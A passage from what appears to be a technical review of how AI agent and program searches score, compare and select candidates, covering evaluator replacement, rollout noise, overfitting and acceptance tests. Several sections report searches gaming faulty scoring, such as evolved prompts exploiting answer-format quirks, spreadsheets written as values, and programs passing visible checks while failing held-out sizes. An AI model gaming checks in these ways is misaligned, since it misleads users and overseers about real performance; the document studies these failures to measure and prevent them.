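| No directed changes to the policy | +0.044 | +21.7 points | −0.055 |

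Removing the diagnostics halved the gain in task score, while removing the archive reduced that gain by about a tenth. The archive mattered more for valid trajectories. So even in a system designed around an archive, much of the improvement on the task depended on telling the proposer what had gone wrong.

### When the evaluator changes

A stored score depends on the evaluator as well as the candidate. Suppose an LLM judge scores candidate A at 8 out of 10, and a stricter judge then takes over and scores candidate B at 7. A stays ahead, although the new judge might have given A only 6.

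Stored comparisons are less sensitive to this problem. They still hold if the new judge grades everything two points lower, but they become unreliable if it grades on different qualities.

Comparisons also lose information that scores keep. A utility can be recomputed with new weights from stored metrics, but not from a list of wins. In a search with one incumbent, each new candidate is compared only with the current incumbent. If A beat B, and C later replaced A and beat D, no stored verdict compares B with D. The written reasons may stay useful longer than the verdicts, since advice about empty files still helps if the judge later changes how much weight to give them.

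*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that deliberately changes its evaluator. Its archive contains both agents and the AI evaluators that grade them. The search runs in epochs, and within each epoch one frozen evaluator grades every agent. At the end of an epoch, the system compares possible replacements on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels, and a replacement takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on those examples.

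The system then erases everything it recorded that depended on the old evaluator. For example, it deletes a reviewer's verdict on a program but keeps the program's test results. It also keeps the program's outputs, so the new evaluator can grade them without running the program again. This regrading happens only when the search returns to that program.

The system spaces these changes further apart as the search goes on, for example after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 evaluations. If each gap is ρ times the last and the search makes B evaluations in total, the total number of records to grade again is at most ρB/(ρ − 1), which is 2B with doubling.

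In three tasks, the ranking of candidates changed permanently after each replacement when old records were erased, whereas without erasure its correlation with the old ranking stayed at 0.90 or higher. Old records can therefore keep a ranking from changing much, but these results don't show that the new ranking is better. In a test on reviewing scientific papers, the selected reviewer matched human decisions 95.0% of the time with erasure and 92.9% without, each with a margin of about 10 points.

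The evidence for replacing the evaluator is stronger. A fixed reviewer agreed with human decisions 78.2% of the time, with a margin of 4.4 points. It eventually accepted all 75 of the AI writer's validation papers, so the search could no longer use its verdicts to improve the writer.

The complete system produced better paper writers than a similar search with a fixed evaluator at about the same search cost. Four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers on average, against 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four came from the system itself, but the other three also preferred its papers. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, its best agent passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks against 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks.

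Changing the selection rule is easier than changing the evaluator. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents and the format of the feedback during a run, but not the evaluator or the recorded scores. The old scores therefore remain valid under the new rule.

### What an archive costs

An archive based on dominance grows quickly with the number of criteria. If 100 candidates have independent scores with no ties, an average of about 5 are non-dominated with two criteria, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. Criteria that tend to improve together produce smaller archives. MOAE's archives held an average of 2.5 candidates after seven rollouts, compared with 4.1 for independent scores.

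A larger archive spreads the same budget over more parents, including some poor candidates that happen to be best on one criterion. In MOAE, each added objective needs another rollout per generation, so two generations would take 11 rollouts with five objectives instead of seven with three. When a prompt passes GEPA's first check, GEPA has to score it on all the selection examples, and this scoring takes up most of its rollouts.

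The user still has to choose one candidate at the end. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that MOAE only "postpones preference commitment". With Gemma, picking the candidate with the highest task score for each request gave an average task score of 0.871 and a risk of 0.247. Picking the safest candidate from the same searches cut the risk to 0.063 but lowered the task score to 0.650, below the 0.748 of the first run.

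MOAE's final rule returned the first run for 79 of the 180 requests, even though each was attempted six more times. Because the rule is lexicographic, it can also select a run with a slightly better trajectory score over one with a much better task score.

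## Noise, repeated selection and exploited shortcuts

A candidate that relies on an AI agent can return a different record on every rollout, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. The evaluator then has to combine several records of each candidate before comparing two candidates. Repeated selection adds to the problem because a search keeps whatever scored well, including candidates that were lucky or exploited a fault in the scoring.

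### Average records and average utilities

Suppose a program's utility is its accuracy if it responds within 150 ms, and 0 otherwise. Program G has 84% accuracy and takes 100 ms in half its runs and 180 ms in the other half. Its average latency is 140 ms, which is within the limit, so calculating utility from its averages gives 84. But the slower half of its runs have a utility of 0, so its average utility across runs is 42.

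Program H has 60% accuracy and always takes 145 ms. Its average utility is 60, so it would serve the user better than G, even though G's average record dominates H's.

Scoring the average record can also understate G's results. If G's slow runs took 220 ms, its average latency would be 160 ms and its average record would score 0, although half its runs would still score 84.

When an evaluator averages records before applying the utility, the direction of the error depends on the utility's shape. Under a concave utility, such as the worst-criterion rule, the average utility is never higher than the utility of the average record, so averaging first can overrate an erratic program but never underrate it. With a gate, averaging first can do either. Applying the utility to each rollout and then averaging, as KAPSO's definition requires, avoids these errors.

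### A cycle between rollouts

Counting wins between single rollouts can produce a cycle even when every score is exact. Suppose three programs each have three equally likely scores.

| Program | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | N, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| N | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | V, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| V | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | M, in 5 of 9 pairings |

M beats N whenever M scores 9, and also when M scores 2 or 4 and N scores 1. N beats V whenever N scores 8, and also when N scores 6 and V scores 3 or 5. V beats M when V scores 5 or 7 and M scores 2 or 4, and also when V scores 3 and M scores 2.

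More rollouts only make these win rates more certain. Averaging the scores removes the cycle and shows that the programs are equal. The two methods can also produce different winners. If V's best score were 7.3 instead of 7, V would have the highest average but would still lose to N in five pairings out of nine.

Pass-or-fail results cannot cycle in this way. Runs in which both programs pass count equally towards both pass rates, so the difference between the two programs' win rates equals the difference between their pass rates. Counting wins therefore ranks the programs by pass rate.

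### Margins that leave pairs undecided

A cautious evaluator ignores small differences between noisy scores. Suppose three candidates have average scores of 80, 82 and 84, and the evaluator requires a lead of at least three points to prefer one candidate to another. The third candidate beats the first, but the other two pairs are undecided, so the rule is incomplete even though the scores rank all three candidates.

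Wins under a fixed margin cannot cycle, because two leads of at least three points add up to a lead of at least six. But if the evaluator treats undecided pairs as ties and breaks them with a second criterion, it can recreate the cycle between programs J, K and L.

The margin should depend on the noise. If the score from one rollout has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so a lead has to reach about 11 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. If each candidate's score is averaged over 16 rollouts, a lead of about 2.8 points is enough.

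That calculation is for one pair chosen in advance. A search picks the highest of many scores, which is more likely to be inflated by noise. With the same noise and one rollout each, the highest scorer among ten equally good candidates will on average score 6 points above its true quality, and the highest among 100 will score 10 points above.

### How much noise there is in agent searches

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan et al., 2026) measures how noise affects searches that improve AI agents by changing the prompts, memories, code or written "skills" around a fixed language model. Zeng and colleagues argue that such searches stall because noisy scores cannot identify the better candidates, not because the LLM fails to propose any. They tested seven search methods, including GEPA and Meta-Harness, with six models on four benchmarks, running 1,030 independent searches and over 2.1 million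 test rollouts.

A method's reported score varies for two reasons. Evaluating the same candidate again gives a different score, with variance σ², and repeating the whole search gives a different candidate, with variance τ². If two methods truly differ by Δ points, the number of searches per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

N = 15.7 × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

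Across 171 results in nine earlier papers, the median lead of a paper's new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five searches per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only six of the 171 results averaged more than one search, and none reported a variance. With one search per method, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench identifies the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The one-point gap between Feedback Descent and GEPA reported earlier could therefore easily be noise.

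### Selectors that did no better than chance

Zeng and colleagues built two pools of 100 skills for Terminal-Bench to separate proposing skills from selecting them. They ran each skill in the first pool 16 times on each of ten test tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and picking the best skill for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%. Most of that rise is luck, since picking the best skill in a simulation where all the skills were equally good still gave 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that better skills existed.

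Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that averaged 57.5% across all ten tasks, but this is weaker evidence. If 100 equally good skills each had 160 pass-or-fail runs, the luckiest would be expected to score up to 10 points above the mean, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

The second pool tested selectors on 11 tasks. On each task, a selector received one rollout per skill, or two for the rules taken from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, another search method. The remaining rollouts provided an estimate of which skill was really better.

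| Selector | Picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Higher score in one rollout | 49.7% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% |
| LLM judge, grading | 45.4% |
| LLM judge, comparing | 49.0% |
| LLM judge that first diagnoses errors | 46.9% |

A result close to 50% is unsurprising with so little data. Suppose one skill succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. After one rollout each, the better skill is ahead 30% of the time, behind 20% of the time and tied 50% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives 55% accuracy. Reaching 95% would take about 130 rollouts of each skill.

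The judges' results are harder to generalise. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model as the agent, and read only one transcript per skill without being told whether the attempt had passed. A stronger judge, or one that read several transcripts, might do better. The estimates of true quality were also noisy, so even a perfect selector would have scored below 100%.

### Gains that disappear on re-evaluation

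A search repeats this unreliable choice in every round. Zeng and colleagues took eight searches for each combination of two methods (GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite) and two models, and re-evaluated every candidate the searches had kept. The searches had scored each candidate once on 18 validation tasks. For the re-evaluation, the researchers used the same tasks but aimed for eight rollouts on each.

The candidates improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the searches' scores, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. One task out of 18 is worth 5.6 points, so a lucky result on a single task accounts for most of an apparent gain of this size.

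A lucky score also blocks later progress, because the search compares new candidates with the incumbent's stored score. In some SkillOpt-Lite runs, an ordinary candidate became the incumbent with a score of around 80%, no later candidate could beat it, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 validation rollouts per candidate, which took 16 times as much validation compute, raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%. This comparison is the most direct support for the hypothesis, because only the precision of the measurement changed.

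### One-sentence shortcuts

Researchers have reported gains of 10 to 40 points from some searches, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest of these gains on 12 benchmarks. They read the evolved instructions, picked the sentence that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that sentence to the original prompt. Across the 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a gain above three points, adding the sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

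Many of these sentences exploited a fault in the scoring. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring and regraded the same candidates, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows five of the benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 nano as the agent and gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Fault in the scoring | Full search | One sentence | Full search, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
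| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Accepted only a bare integer | +55.3 | +54.7 | +1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Read formulas as empty cells | +31.1 | +29.0 | +6.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option was correct whenever it appeared | +27.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | Required an exact match in wording | +23.3 | +18.2 | +5.8 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | Required a near-exact match in wording | +21.0 | +18.9 | −0.2 |

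On LiveMathematicianBench, the single sentence failed because the model rarely followed it. The model did follow the evolved skill, which described the trick at greater length and repeated it just before the final answer.

On SpreadsheetBench, searches were more likely to find a shortcut when it added more points to the score. Under the faulty scoring, writing values instead of formulas was worth about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. Under the repaired scoring, it was still worth about six points because the software could not evaluate some formulas, but only two of 12 new candidates kept the behaviour.

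Searches also found real improvements when one change helped on most tasks. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts retrieved more of the relevant articles, and a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, largely because the original agent remembered only its last two steps. A noisy selection rule still picks changes with large measured effects, whether or not those effects are genuine.

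Some apparent shortcuts are useful. If the user's software can read only a bare integer, teaching the model to write one is a real improvement. It becomes a shortcut when the user takes the higher score as evidence of better mathematics.

### Programs with deterministic scores

The study's main limitation is that it did not test program search with deterministic scoring, as in AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. If a program gets the same score every time, no rollout noise can mislead the search. Zeng and colleagues note that such searches have made steady gains on tasks such as speeding up GPU code, and they leave open whether their hypothesis applies there. They also tested selectors only on Terminal-Bench, with one model as the agent.

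Deterministic checks can still miss faults, because they cover only some inputs. Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, had LLMs evolve fast scientific programs for Apple's graphics processors and then tested the results on problem sizes the search had not used. One program by Claude Opus ran 10.6 times as fast as the original and passed every visible check, but gave badly wrong statistical results at the new size. Another appeared to be three times as fast but was four times slower on the held-out problem. More rollouts at the visible sizes would not have revealed either fault, because both appeared only at the held-out sizes.

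*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) extends this method to 12 cryptographic tasks, where the output has to match the correct answer bit for bit. The evaluator runs the held-out test only once, on the final program, and never includes the result in the feedback, so the search cannot adapt to it.

### The gap between validation and test scores

Machine-learning competitions have a similar separation. An agent trains models and submits the one with the best validation score, and the organisers score it on a hidden test set. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, estimated that agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the candidate with the best test score from the same search. For two of the four agents, using test scores throughout the search brought no further benefit, so their whole loss came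 from the final choice. A better selection rule could not close the whole gap, because choosing by test score also favours candidates that scored well by luck.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to inconsistent measurement. In earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. A lucky split could make a poor candidate look good, and a bug in the evaluation code could produce a perfect score that no later candidate could beat. The new system uses the same split for every candidate, hides the answers, computes the scores outside the agent, and reserves separate data for the final choice.

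With these changes, the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without them, it stayed at about the 57th. Results changed little when the final choice was made with data the search had already used instead of the reserved data, so the agent had not overfitted much. The experiment removed all the changes together, so it does not show which one mattered most.

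A search can also limit overfitting by revealing less about each result. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude Opus agents only one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether it beat the best so far. On all eight data sets, these agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to bound the error in the measured accuracy. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. The agent's model can depend on the validation data only through that sequence, so there are at most that many models to account for. With 5,000 validation examples, this guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. The evaluator still compares numerical scores internally,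 so the benefit comes from hiding those scores from the agent, not from replacing the utility.

Agents with full scores hardly overfitted in these experiments, which seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 5,000 examples, but about 12 points for a 50% pass rate on 18 tasks.

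Bertran and colleagues also induced overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. They then gave a fresh agent a description of each method in at most 128 tokens, without the validation data, and treated a checkpoint as overfitted if the agent couldn't match the original score. This test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

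Newer models can still overfit. In a run published by Bespoke Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 worked on speeding up text generation on ordinary processors. A later submission improved its validation score but scored lower on the hidden test than an earlier one.

### Testing a candidate before accepting it

A search can require enough evidence that a candidate is better, rather than accepting any higher score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those that both pass or both fail. Each remaining task counts as a win or a loss for the candidate.

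The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. It accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the incumbent if the evidence runs out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, or ten wins with one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test can therefore stop at any time without weakening this guarantee.

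ZayxShawn compared this test with a "greedy" rule that accepts any higher score, using small Qwen2.5 models that answered school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which did not help on fresh problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both rules ended with about the same accuracy, so the benefit of PACE was that it accepted fewer useless changes.

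In a second experiment, the agent's answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring evidence before accepting a change rather than from the betting method. The experiments used only three to five runs per setting.

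The guarantee applies to each decision separately. If a search tests 100 useless candidates, it may still accept about five of them.

PACE can also miss small improvements. A candidate that fixes 12% of tasks and breaks 9% has a net gain of three points, close to the median lead in Zeng and colleagues' survey. It wins 57% of the tasks where its result differs from the incumbent's. With PACE's bet size, the losses usually outweigh the wins, and the candidate has at best about a one-in-four chance of acceptance, however many tasks the search runs. With smaller bets, PACE would eventually detect the gain, but it would need roughly 1,400 tasks.

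### False acceptances by an evaluator that an LLM wrote

When no evaluator exists, an LLM can write one, but this adds another source of error. In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote a checking program for each of 30 file-management tasks, along with examples of correct and incorrect results. A search then improved an agent's workflow using only the output of these programs. The benchmark's own checker measured the outcome and was not used in the search.

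The generated programs agreed with the benchmark's checker on all 141 of their own examples, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced. Using the programs still raised the number of tasks solved with GLM-5.2 as the agent from 6 to 18.

For GLM-5.2, the programs wrongly accepted only 3 of 66 incorrect results (4.5%). But they accepted just 21 results in total, so one in seven acceptances was wrong. A search also continues until a result passes, and if errors were independent, 15 incorrect attempts at this rate would have about a 50% chance of producing a false acceptance. In practice, a program tends to reject the same mistake every time, so the risk depends on how many new kinds of mistake the search produces.

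Li and colleagues corrected the programs by comparing each wrongly accepted result with a correct one from Claude and turning the difference into new test cases. This removed all three false acceptances. However, the benchmark's checker had identified the wrong results, and a user without such a checker would need another way to find them.

### Whether gates or comparisons resist exploitation

Changing the form of the selection rule does not correct a faulty measurement. If the evaluator reads every formula as an empty cell, a weighted sum, a gate on the number of correct cells and a direct comparison of that number all favour programs that write plain values. A comparison can help only if it uses other evidence, such as a judge who opens the spreadsheet.

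The form of the selection rule matters more when the search exploits the trade-offs between criteria. In the medical experiment described earlier, training on all-or-nothing groups of criteria, which work somewhat like gates, harmed the answers' appropriateness less than training on a weighted sum did. Gates therefore seem less open to this kind of exploitation than sums, but most of the damage remained. The experiment trained a model's weights, so the figures may not apply to a search that only selects candidates.

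Gates are more vulnerable to noise than weighted sums. Suppose a correct program passes each of 50 unreliable tests with probability 99%. It passes an average of 49.5 tests, so a weighted sum barely changes, but it passes all 50 in only 61% of runs. Repeated attempts can also let a defective program through. If a defective program has a 10% chance of passing the gate, a search that produces 20 equally defective versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Running the gate again on the selected version, with fresh tests, would reject most of these false passes.
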